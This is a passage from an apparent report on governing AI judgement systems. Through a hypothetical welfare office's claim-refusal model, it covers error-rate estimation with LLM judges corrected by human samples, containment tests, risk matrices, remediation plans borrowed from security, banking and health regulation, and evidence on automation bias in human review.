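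Appeals data lead to very different estimates. Insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed in 2014–2016, according to earlier work by the inspector general. In 2018 they refused 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, or about 6%. For the share of refusals that were wrong, 75% looks far too high and 6% too low. If the 13% had held for all of 2018, about 195,000 refusals would have been wrong, more than twice the number that appeals corrected. The comparison is rough, since the years and insurers don't match exactly and an insurer may reverse a decision because it received a new document. Even so, the gap between 75% and 13% is too wide to rely on appeals to estimate the error rate.

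Changes over time are also hard to interpret. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. An increase in reversals over those years could mean that insurers made more mistakes or that more people appealed. Comparisons between types of insurance have a similar problem. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in private Medicare plans, 47% in Medicaid managed care, and 43% in the federal marketplace, but different people may appeal in each.

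Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. For an effect that didn't appear in the trials, it recommends the rule of three, even though this can overstate how common a rare effect is. Reports are still useful for discovering problems. If three claimants complain that the model ignored their rent arrears, the office should investigate that day.

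Appeals are one form of the selective labels problem, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released them. A prediction tool may therefore look accurate when tested on released defendants, but its accuracy for jailed defendants is unknown. The judge may also have noticed something that never entered the record, such as a threat made in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* explains that this makes it even harder to tell whether an algorithm would improve on the human decision.

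Some researchers get around part of the problem by using disagreement between decision-makers. If a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained, the outcomes of those releases are evidence about the strict judge's decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier methods that rely on such differences. An organisation that replaces forty caseworkers with one model loses these differences, because the same model decides every case.

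After the welfare office refuses a claim, a caseworker can still tell from the file whether the claimant qualified. To get a comparable answer, an employer would have to hire a few randomly chosen applicants from the bottom of its ranking.

### Correcting a cheap AI judge with a small human sample

Caseworkers can't reread 40,000 files, but a second language model could, marking every refusal that looks wrong. It would make mistakes too, so its count can't go straight into the exposure formula. The office can correct the count with the 300 files its caseworkers have already decided. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set it out for yes-or-no questions:

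corrected rate = judge's rate in all cases − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the AI judge flags 3.2% of all cases as wrong refusals. In the random sample it flags 3.0%, while the caseworkers find 2.0%. It overcounted by one percentage point in the sample, so the office subtracts one point from the overall figure and gets 2.2%, or 880 wrong refusals a year.

The subtraction works because the sample is random, so the judge's average error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error across all cases, whatever causes the error. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

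How much precision the office gains depends on how closely the judge follows the caseworkers from file to file. Suppose five of the judge's nine flags in the sample match the six errors that the caseworkers found. By the variance formula in Chen and colleagues, simple subtraction is then about as precise as 350 human-checked files. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it follows the humans less closely. Here it would apply only about 55% of the judge's adjustment and arrive at 2.1%. Its precision follows a formula that appears in Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*:

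effective sample = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In this formula, n is the number of human-checked cases, N is the total number of cases, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge and the humans. In the office's example, ρ² is about 0.45, so the 300 checked files are about as informative as 545 would be without the judge. The sample contains only six errors, so ρ² is very uncertain, and the office shouldn't promise anyone the benefit of the extra 245 files.

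A test with real data showed a similar gain. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that an AI judge was about 13 percentage points off on a benchmark called R-Judge. The corrected methods removed that bias, and their 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. Without the judge, an organisation would need roughly 40% to 55% more human labels to get intervals that narrow. The judge's answers alone gave the narrowest interval, but it was invalid.

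The correction is still needed when agreement is high. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the caseworkers 98% of the time. Better measures allow for agreement by chance, but they can also mislead. Arawjo simulated researchers who used raw AI scores to compare two equally good systems. A standard test should wrongly report a difference in 5% of such comparisons. In one case with yes-or-no scores, it did so in about 37%, even though Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.81. An office that used a raw AI judge to choose between two equally good model versions could easily conclude that one was better.

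Arawjo recommends drawing the human-checked cases completely at random and tuning the judge's instructions on other cases. Otherwise the judge will look better on the sample than it is elsewhere. A judge isn't worth using if its ρ² is below 0.2. A ρ² of 0.4 multiplies the effective sample size by about 1.5.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and never fewer than 15. That is far too few for rare errors. At an error rate of 2%, more than half of all random samples of 30 files contain no errors. If the judge also flags nothing in the sample, the judge and the human labels agree perfectly, and the correction is zero with no apparent uncertainty. Arawjo suggests then adding two invented cases to each group, with the judge wrong once in each direction, and disclosing them. For the office, checking more real files would be better.

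An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, adjusts the judge's overall error count using the share of true errors the judge catches and the share of correct decisions it does not flag. In the office's example this also gives about 2.2%. But the share of errors caught would be estimated from only six files, and Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples.

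### Can the office stop the harm in time?

An annual total doesn't show whether the office could correct an error before it hurts someone. A simple test is whether the harm takes longer to occur than the office takes to detect the error and respond. If it does, the harm is containable.

Suppose a claimant who is wrongly refused falls behind with the rent after 7 days. The office learns of errors through appeals, which take 90 days on average, and needs another 14 days to correct the decision and pay. The harm comes 97 days before the remedy, so the office fails the test.

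During those 104 days the model decides about 11,400 more claims. If a fault appears on the first day and the error rate is 2%, the office will send out about 230 wrong refusals before it pays the first claimant, or 490 at the upper bound of 4.3%. The 90 days apply only to people who appeal, and wrong refusals sent to everyone else may never be detected.

Faster payment wouldn't be enough, because detection alone takes longer than the harm takes to occur. Weekly random checks would reveal a widespread fault much sooner, but correction would still take 14 days, which is too late for the first people affected. The office could pass the test by having someone read each refusal before the letter goes out. If claimants can object within the week, it could also pass by making provisional payments while an objection is open, which would delay the harm.

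The test should compare the fastest plausible harm with the slowest plausible detection, because averages can be misleading. If most claimants can manage for a month but some lose their electricity after three days, the office should use three days for them.

The test and the exposure formula serve different purposes. An organisation may be able to keep using a system while assessing it if the exposure is large but containable. If a smaller exposure fails the test, the organisation needs an interim control first, because any money it pays later would come after the damage.

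### The dispute over risk matrices

Many organisations would use a risk matrix instead of calculating exposure. This is a grid on which staff score each risk for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores to rank the risks.

Suppose the welfare office also uses a model to sort 2 million incoming letters a year. Staff checked 60 and found no mistakes, so the upper bound on the error rate is 5%. A misrouted letter costs about 2 euros in staff time. At a risk workshop, participants score misrouted letters 5 for likelihood, because somebody receives the wrong post nearly every day, and 2 for severity. They score wrong refusals 2 for likelihood, because they hardly ever hear of one, and 4 for severity.

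| | Letters | Hardship claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per year | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Error bound | 5% | 4.3% |
| Harm per error | 2 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Upper bound on yearly loss | 0.2 million euros | about 2.6 million euros |
| Matrix score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The letters rank highest, although the upper bound on the loss is about 13 times as high for claims as for letters. One reason is that a harm 750 times as large received only twice the severity score. The other is that the participants scored how often they noticed errors, and wrongly refused claimants are easy to miss.

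Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of such a reversal, with two fuel-leak hazards.

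Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that they can then do worse than a random ranking. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the article, points out that such mixtures are quite common. Letters and hardship claims are one such mixture.

Talbot (2018) defends matrices, arguing that they produce timely results in a workshop, keep participants on track and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. He also notes that Cox recommended using matrices "with caution" and explaining the judgements behind them, which is not a call to abandon them. Talbot considers the article's table of consequences a poor example of how to define severity.

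Better definitions help. If each step on both scales represented a tenfold increase, and staff added the scores, claims would rank above letters. But staff would need rough figures for volume, error rate and harm to place the two systems on those scales, and they could quickly multiply those figures instead.

Cox's proof shows how a matrix can go wrong, but not how often that happens in real workshops. He also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and the exposure formula hasn't been tested that way either. The formula's advantage is that a reader can see which number is doubtful and replace it. A matrix is still reasonable for a first discussion of 200 systems that nobody has figures for, as long as likelihood can be marked "unknown". Once the office has counted its claims and letters, it has little reason to go back to matrix scores.

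### One model in many places

The exposure formula gives an expected loss, which doesn't show whether losses occur separately or all at once. Suppose twenty welfare offices each face a 5% chance that their system misreads the rule on part-time earnings. If they use unrelated systems, one office on average will have the fault, and it is almost impossible for all twenty to have it. If they all use the same model, the average is still one office, but there is a 95% chance that none has the fault and a 5% chance that all twenty do.

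Human caseworkers share some mistakes too, especially if they had the same training. But one may be too strict about savings and another too lenient, so a claimant who moves to another district may get a different result. If both districts use the same model, the claimant is likely to meet the same error again. The harm per error may also be greater than the formula assumes. A job applicant can usually recover from one wrongful rejection, but may be unable to find work if every employer in the field uses the same ranking software.

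An organisation can look for this risk by sorting its register by model version. Ten entries that look minor may all depend on one vendor's model, and a single update could make the evidence for all ten out of date on the same day. But when one office discovers a fault, it can warn the other nineteen.

Shared models also matter when executives add up exposures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three bounds gives a result more pessimistic than each bound alone. If ten systems have unrelated faults, their error rates are very unlikely to all be at their upper bounds together, so the sum of the bounds overstates the total. If the ten use the same model, many errors in one system in a given year could easily coincide with many errors in the others, and the sum is a more reasonable guide to the worst case.

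### Harms that should not have a price

The office's figure of 1,500 euros is an average, and some people lose much more. If one in every hundred wrongly refused claimants loses their home, that is eight households a year at the estimated error rate, and between three and 17 across the interval. An analyst could put a price on a lost home and include it in the average, but the resulting total would not show the eight evictions, and the model's savings on staff might exceed it.

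Some harms should therefore stay out of the euro figure. Death, serious injury, wrongful detention and the loss of a home should be left out because later payment doesn't undo them. Unlawful discrimination should be left out because an organisation isn't entitled to discriminate against people even if the savings would cover their compensation. For all these harms, the card should give the number of people who could be affected, as a range based on the range for the error rate, and the organisation should set a limit before it looks at the savings.

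A reasonable objection is that governments do put a value on lives saved when they choose between road-safety schemes, because they have to allocate a budget, and that a harm without a price can end up counting as zero. This can easily happen in a register if a spreadsheet adds up only the euro column. Anyone who summarises the card should therefore give the count alongside the money, so that executives read "up to 2.6 million euros and 17 lost homes a year".

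## Remediation plans and the fields they are borrowed from

The welfare office now has a figure for the exposure row of its card, but the remediation plan row is still blank. Other fields have written such plans for years, because agencies run computer systems with known security holes, banks use models that nobody has validated, and hospitals adopt devices before the evidence is complete. Each field has rules about who may allow this and on what terms, but the rules differ in how strictly they end the permission.

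### Security plans and their audit record

American federal agencies record known security weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", as required by CA-5, a control in NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53. Suppose an assessor finds that former employees can still log in to a system. The system's owner enters the weakness in the plan, along with the repair, the staff and money it needs, and a date for each step. A senior manager, the authorising official, then reviews the plan and the assessment together. If the official accepts the remaining risk, the system may run, sometimes with conditions or only until a set date. The owner updates the plan as later tests and audits produce new findings.

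Under CA-5, the agency sets the deadlines. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, has traditionally been stricter, giving providers 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. A provider waiting for another company's fix had to record that it was waiting and keep asking for the fix. An independent assessor checked closed items once a year.

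These deadlines depend on a risk rating, which an unassessed AI judgement doesn't have. An organisation could base the rating on the upper error bound, so a system nobody has checked gets the shortest deadline. Teams would then have a reason to start checking early.

Auditors have found that many of these plans don't get finished. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported about 6,000 unresolved security risks in the department's plans for fiscal year 2013 and about 9,000 for 2014. Part of the increase may reflect better scanning, and the totals don't separate trivial weaknesses from dangerous ones. Still, the department wasn't closing weaknesses as fast as it found them.

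Some plans also end before the work is finished. In 2013 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 19 security repairs that the Internal Revenue Service had approved and closed as complete. Eight of them (42%) were only partly done.

These audits are old and cover two agencies, and auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. We can't tell from them whether the agencies would have done worse without plans, so they provide little evidence on whether plans work. They do show that an entry marked "closed" may need to be checked again.

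That lesson probably applies at least as strongly to AI. A security team can often check a repair by rerunning a scan. Deciding whether a gap in AI judgement is closed depends on testing a sample, and the result can change with who chose the cases and who supplied the reference answers. A later model update can also reopen the gap. But nobody has published a comparable count of AI gaps that were wrongly closed.

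### Banks and unvalidated models

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. Under SR 11-7, American guidance from 2011, people with no stake in a model should normally validate it before the bank relies on it. FDIC (2024), a federal bank supervisor's copy of the guidance, also covers cases where such validation isn't possible.

If there is too little data, the bank should document the problem, tell the model's users and senior management, and add controls that compensate for the uncertainty. The staff who control model risk can also grant a temporary exception from the usual validation, but it should come with a timeline for finishing the work and limits on how the bank uses the model in the meantime. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies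 are resolved. Internal auditors check whether validation happens on time and whether the controls make up for its weaknesses, but they don't repeat the validation themselves.

SR 11-7 also warns that users are less likely to challenge a model when its results benefit them, and may take favourable results as a sign that the risk is low. Managers at the welfare office could easily make this mistake, since every wrong refusal saves money. SR 11-7 gives a similar warning about safety margins: a bank that makes its estimates more cautious may feel that it has dealt with the problem and stop improving the model. An interim control (a limit or check that applies until the gap is closed) can have the same effect, because a gap seems less urgent once somebody is checking every day.

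The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It still generally expects models to be validated before first use, but accepts that an urgent business need may justify using one earlier. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Unlike SR 11-7, the passage on early use doesn't mention a timeline for finishing the validation, so an organisation that borrows from banking guidance should follow SR 11-7 on this point.

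The new guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information on such systems. Until they issue more specific guidance, an American bank that uses a language model to judge complaints has to adapt rules made for other models.

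British rules have a wider scope. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, took effect in May 2024 for firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The principles cover every model that informs a business decision, regardless of technology. The regulator counts as an "exception" any use of an unvalidated model, or continued use of a model that persistently misses its performance targets. For important models, exceptions to the rules on use should be temporary and have the support of senior management. The bank should use its model inventory to track repairs of significant deficiencies, and whoever approves a model should make sure that the validators' recommendations lead to action.

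A British bank should also adjust the output of a model that it uses under such an exception. If it doubts an estimate of loan losses, for instance, it might add 10%. The regulator wants triggers that set off validation and repair when a bank relies on an adjustment for too long. The welfare office can borrow the triggers, but a refusal isn't a number it can adjust. Its nearest equivalent is to hold back the refusals it trusts least and have a person decide those cases.

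The Prudential Regulation Authority allows some firms a fixed period to close a gap. Under its *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), a firm that first gets permission to use its own capital model has 12 months to meet the principles.

### Health technology in early use

NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to use, began piloting "early value assessment" in 2022. It has since made the procedure part of its regular work under the name "early use", according to a paper for NICE's *Board meeting*. The manual containing the procedure applies to guidance begun after 14 July 2025 (NICE, 2025).

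NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* (2025) covers only products that have UK regulatory approval and could address an unmet need. Assessors first gather the available evidence. NICE may then recommend a product conditionally while researchers collect the missing evidence, but only if the health service can manage the clinical, economic and system risks of early use.

According to NICE, outside academics identified the possible gaps during the pilot, and a panel outlined ways to close them before NICE published its recommendation. The permission therefore came with a research plan. In a consultation draft, NICE said conditional recommendations would last for a fixed period. The contents list of NICE's current manual includes a process for re-evaluating the product.

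Under its plans from the pilot, NICE could also withdraw its guidance early if data collection fell behind or looked unlikely to answer the questions. Companies had to report significant changes to the technology, a useful requirement for AI products that change often.

NICE has also turned AI products down, which makes its conditional approvals more credible. In 2023 it let hospitals use several programs that outline organs for radiotherapy, provided that a professional reviewed the outlines. In the same year it asked for more research before the health service adopted AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays of patients referred by their family doctors.

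| | Federal security | US banks under SR 11-7 | UK banks | NICE early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits the gap | Authorising official in the agency | Staff who control model risk | The bank's approval body, with support from senior management | NICE |
| What limits apply | Conditions on the authorisation | Limits on use and compensating controls | Restrictions on use and adjusted output | Regulatory approval and manageable risks |
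| When permission ends | On any date the official sets | When the timeline for validation runs out | After a "temporary" period that the bank defines | After a fixed period |
| Who verifies closure | An assessor | Independent validators, with internal audit checking the process | Independent validators | NICE, in a new evaluation |

Of the four, only NICE is outside the organisation that wants to use the technology. A welfare office or an employer has no such body to turn to, so it has to make its own assessment somewhat independent of the people who want to use the technology.

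### What a plan for an AI judgement needs

A remediation plan needs an owner with the power to change the system or switch it off. If the head of hardship payments can't change the vendor's contract, the plan also has to name someone who can. The owner shouldn't be the person who accepts the risk. Banks separate these roles because the people who run a model usually gain from keeping it in use.

The plan should state its funding in hours and money. If the closing test needs 1,200 hours of caseworkers' time and nobody has released them, the completion date is of little use. Milestones should be events that an outsider can confirm, such as "corrected version in use by 14 December". "Improve the prompt" is too vague because it could describe almost any amount of work.

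The interim control should start first, since it protects people while the rest of the work is under way. The plan then needs a closure criterion, the result that lets the office mark the entry closed. The office has to set this criterion before testing, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the test shows. Somebody outside the owner's team should draw the sample and confirm the result.

The permission ends on its expiry date even if nothing has gone wrong, and sooner if a problem sets off a stop trigger. If the date passes without a decision, the system should stop or do less by default. Anyone who wants an extension should need a more senior signature than last time and should have to explain what the previous period achieved. Otherwise, the easiest way to deal with an overdue plan is to enter a new date.

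### Four decisions, and a date for "no known fix"

Wallich and Douglas's debt card offers four decisions about a gap: fix it, constrain the system, invest in discovery, or accept the gap temporarily.

Fixing suits gaps with a known remedy. It can mean gathering missing evidence about a model or correcting a model that the evidence shows is poor. The welfare office's audit gathered the missing evidence and found an error rate of about 2%. The entry stays open because the office relies on the claim that wrongly refused claimants are rare, and the evidence doesn't support that claim.

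Constraining the model reduces what can go wrong in the meantime. The office could let it grant claims but not refuse them, or cap the number it decides each week.

An organisation invests in discovery when nobody knows how to close the gap. For example, an employer that uses software to rank applicants and can't follow up the rejected ones could pay for research, perhaps by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants. The results may not provide a usable error rate.

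Accepting a gap temporarily means that a named person agrees in writing to take responsibility for it until a stated date. The document should include the number of people exposed as well as a description of the risk, so that the signer accepts both.

"No known fix" is the most dangerous entry in a register because it can remain true year after year. The team can keep reporting that research continues, without missing a deadline, while the software goes on ranking applicants. Such an entry needs a fallback date. For example, if the employer has no way to measure wrong rejections by 1 June, recruiters read every application from then on and use the software only to decide the order in which they read them. The date limits how long applicants bear the risk of waiting for the research, even if the research takes longer to succeed.

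The fallback has to be something the organisation can do. SR 11-7 tells banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. If an employer has dismissed everyone who used to read applications, it can't switch to human reading on 1 June, and managers will probably extend the deadline.

### The welfare office's plan

The office combines three of the decisions. It constrains the model at once, fixes it by December, and accepts the remaining risk until February.

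| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of hardship payments |
| Risk accepted by | Director of the office, after hearing the internal auditor |
| Funding | 1,120 hours for daily checks, 1,200 hours for the closing test, and the vendor's fee for corrections |
| Interim control from 2 November 2026 | Caseworkers reread ten randomly chosen refusals a day. Refusals to people facing eviction or disconnection wait until a caseworker has decided the claim. |
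| Milestones | Causes of the known errors identified by 30 November. Corrected version in use by 14 December. Closing test from 4 January to 12 February. |
| Closure criterion | No wrong refusals among 600 randomly chosen decisions by the corrected version. The auditor draws the cases. One attempt. |
| Expiry date | 22 February 2027. After that the model may grant claims but not refuse them. |
| Stop trigger | Seven or more wrong refusals among the 30 checked in any three days, a correction that takes longer than two days, or an unannounced model update |

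The office uses daily checks to pass the containment test, which it failed when it learned of errors only through appeals. It expects the checks to reveal a fault within three days. It also lets caseworkers pay without a second approval, which cuts correction time to two days. The total is now five days, while a wrongly refused claimant falls behind with the rent after seven. Five days is still too long for people who could lose their electricity after three, so their refusals wait for a caseworker.

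Three days is realistic only for finding a fault that affects many people. Caseworkers reread 30 refusals in that time, which gives them a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal if the fault makes one in ten wrong, but only a 26% chance if it makes one in a hundred wrong. After finding a fault, the office has to trace everyone else it affected. The model sends out about 33 refusals a day, so there would be around 165 to search after five days.

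The checks are much less effective against scattered errors with no common cause. Caseworkers see about 30% of refusals, so they miss about 70% of the mistakes. If errors continue at 2% for all 16 weeks, roughly 170 people will lose a total of a quarter of a million euros without the office noticing. At the upper bound of 4.3%, about 370 people would be affected. The director's risk acceptance should include both figures.

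The office could instead reread every refusal. That would take about 3,700 hours over the 16 weeks, about 2,600 more than the daily checks. If reviewers caught every mistake, which is not guaranteed, the extra work would come to about 15 hours for each of those 170 people. That seems well worth doing when a person stands to lose 1,500 euros or a home. The director needs a good reason to turn it down, such as a shortage of trained caseworkers, and should write that reason on the card.

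The closing test requires 600 checks without an error. By the rule of three, this puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 3/600, or 0.5%. That rate would still allow up to 200 wrong refusals a year, so a closed gap can still cause harm. At its present error rate of 2%, the model would have less than one chance in 100,000 of passing. The first audit's six errors and 294 clean files don't count towards the corrected version's test.

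A good model can easily fail this test, since a corrected version that wrongly refuses only one claim in 1,000 has a 55% chance of getting through 600 checks without an error. The office could instead check about 950 decisions and allow one error, which gives the same assurance and raises that model's chance of passing to about 75%. It has to choose between the two tests before it starts checking. If it repeats the 600 checks until a run has no errors, a model with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing each time, and an almost 19% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

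If the model still refuses 30% of claims, about 180 of the 600 decisions will be refusals. The office could therefore get nearly the same bound on wrong refusals by reviewing only 180 randomly chosen refusals. Reviewing all 600 decisions would also let it find wrong approvals among the other 420.

### Tracking many plans at once

Suppose a large agency has 60 open gaps, adds six a month and closes four. After a year it has 84, even though staff have closed 48 and could report that as a success. At the same pace, it would need another 21 months to clear the 84, even if nobody found a new gap.

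Rising inflow isn't necessarily bad. A register may have no new entries because the organisation has stopped looking for them, and a manager who is blamed for every new entry will soon stop adding them. The agency should therefore compare inflow with closure, but not set a target for fewer entries. If closure can't keep up, the agency needs more people to do the checking or fewer new uses of AI.

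The age of open entries shows which gaps people are avoiding. A team can close four easy gaps a month while the welfare model stays at the bottom of the list for two years. The average age can hide this because new entries lower it, so executives should also see the oldest entries by name, with the exposure for each.

The overdue share is easy to manipulate. If 15 of the 60 entries have passed their dates, 25% are overdue. If the owners then extend 12 of those dates, the share falls to 5%, even though nobody has tested anything. The White House budget office addressed this in 2001 by instructing agencies to leave the original completion date in their security plans unchanged and record the actual one separately. An AI register should do the same, and count an entry as overdue once its original date has passed.

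Reopened entries show how reliable closure is. Someone independent could re-examine five closed entries each quarter, checking the sample and the reference answers. The agency should count entries reopened because the original closure was wrong separately from entries reopened because a vendor changed the model. Wrong closures suggest owners are declaring success too early. Reopening after a model change is routine, and if vendors update their models several times a year, a register with no such reopenings would be suspicious.

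### Whether the system should run in the meantime

Some people would stop any AI judgement that affects individuals until someone has measured its errors. A wrong refusal harms claimants, who didn't agree to take part in a trial. Stopping also gives managers a strong reason to finish the assessment, since they lose the savings until then. SR 11-7 supports much of this view, because it makes validation before use the norm and allows earlier use only as an exception.

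The harm from stopping the system depends on what replaces it. If the caseworkers' error rate is 3%, as the office assumed when it compared them with the model, they would wrongly refuse 1,200 people a year, against the model's 800. A backlog could also delay payments to everyone who qualifies. But the office couldn't have used this argument against stopping before its audit, because it knew neither figure. The audit took 600 hours, which ten caseworkers could finish in eight working days, so a short pause while they do it is hard to object to.

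Others would deploy first, because some evidence comes only from use. NICE's procedure partly rests on this. A hospital can't learn from old scans alone whether doctors will act on a program's warnings or whether patients will get treatment sooner. The argument is much weaker for the welfare office. It could run the model silently on real claims while caseworkers made the decisions, then compare the model's outputs with theirs. This would give the office the same error rate as deployment would, without exposing claimants to the model's errors.

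The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an organisation can get reference answers without acting on the AI's output. If it can, "we need to deploy to learn" is a poor reason for exposing anyone. Otherwise, the organisation learns from deployment only if it has arranged to collect the results.

The middle course is to keep running the system with the gap open, under a dated plan to close it. All three borrowed procedures permit some version of this. Critics can fairly say that it allows systems to run that should not. Before the register existed, someone might have switched off an unchecked model out of embarrassment. Now the model has an entry, an owner and a completion date, and a manager can tell a worried caseworker that the problem is being dealt with. The thousands of unresolved risks at Veterans Affairs show how long a gap can stay open this way.

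The charge is weaker if recording a gap is separate from giving permission to keep using the system. Anyone should be able to record a gap, but doing so should authorise nothing. Permission should need its own signature and lapse by default, as it does in principle for some federal AI uses in the United States, where agencies must discontinue them or obtain a waiver. No permission should be given if a system can cause harm that later payment won't undo and the organisation can't catch errors in time. The system should stop making those decisions until an interim control is working. By that rule, the welfare office should immediately hold back its refusals to people facing eviction, rather than wait for the plan to start on 2 November.

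For gaps that pass the containment test, a dated plan is usually better than stopping, provided the dates have consequences. An organisation can check whether they do by looking at the entries in its own register whose permission has expired. If nearly all of them received a new date and none led to a system doing less, the critics are right about that register.

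## Experiments on human review and AI judges as interim controls

The welfare office's plan assumes that a caseworker who rereads a wrong refusal will notice the error. The caseworker may miss it, especially if they see the model's refusal first. An organisation with too few caseworkers may write "checked by a second model" on the card instead, but the second model can miss errors too.

A check's catch rate is the share of wrong judgements it catches. Researchers have measured rates from below 25% to 100%, depending on the task, the checker and how much the checker looked up. An organisation therefore can't copy a catch rate from a published study onto its own card.

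### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical trials come closest to the caseworker's situation. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how far doctors follow wrong suggestions from ChatGPT. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented patient cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors, meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and that the doctors given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

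The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included that comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what the professionals achieved unaided.

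The main result of the ChatGPT trial was a composite score for diagnostic reasoning, not a catch rate. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to measuring one. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%.

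Qazi's team then tested a way to make doctors more alert in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average accuracy rating three other language models gave the suggestion. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors saw both cues together, so we can't separate their effects. The traffic light is also an AI judgement, and a green light on a wrong suggestion could make a doctor less careful.

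Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce misplaced trust and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The order of work may matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes Columbia University research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. The welfare office should therefore hide the model's answer during its daily checks, as it did in the audit.

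AI can also make human reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing lawsuits that a creditor wins because the debtor never responds. Reviewers must check whether the creditor's papers meet each legal requirement, such as a correct balance and a debt recent enough to sue over. With the tool, which cited the relevant evidence, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance.

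The errors in that study were in the creditors' filings, and nobody planted wrong advice in the tool, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch AI mistakes. It does suggest that AI is more useful in a review when it points caseworkers to evidence they can quickly check, such as page 4 of a bank statement, than when it just says "refuse".

### Why reviewers may do worse, or better, at work

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most offices. Half of the suggestions in the second ChatGPT trial were wrong, as were 30% in the main part of the mammogram study. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested decision support for emergency trauma care, gave each participant three wrong recommendations out of twelve. At the welfare office, about one refusal in fifteen is wrong. A caseworker who has just agreed with fourteen refusals may well skim the next one, so catch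 rates could be lower in everyday review than in the laboratory.

Time pressure probably lowers them further, but neither ChatGPT trial varied the time available. In the protocol for the second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) list fatigue and incentives to work efficiently among the pressures in real clinics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that case-by-case human review becomes rubber-stamping at high volume. That is plausible, but an office can't work out from it whether the decline starts at ten files a day or at fifty.

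Real work also has advantages that experiments leave out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of such tools used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A caseworker can ring the claimant, ask a colleague about an odd document, or remember the same landlord from last month. Because some conditions of real work improve review and others worsen it, an office has to measure its own reviewers rather than subtract a few points from a laboratory figure.

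### What a second model misses

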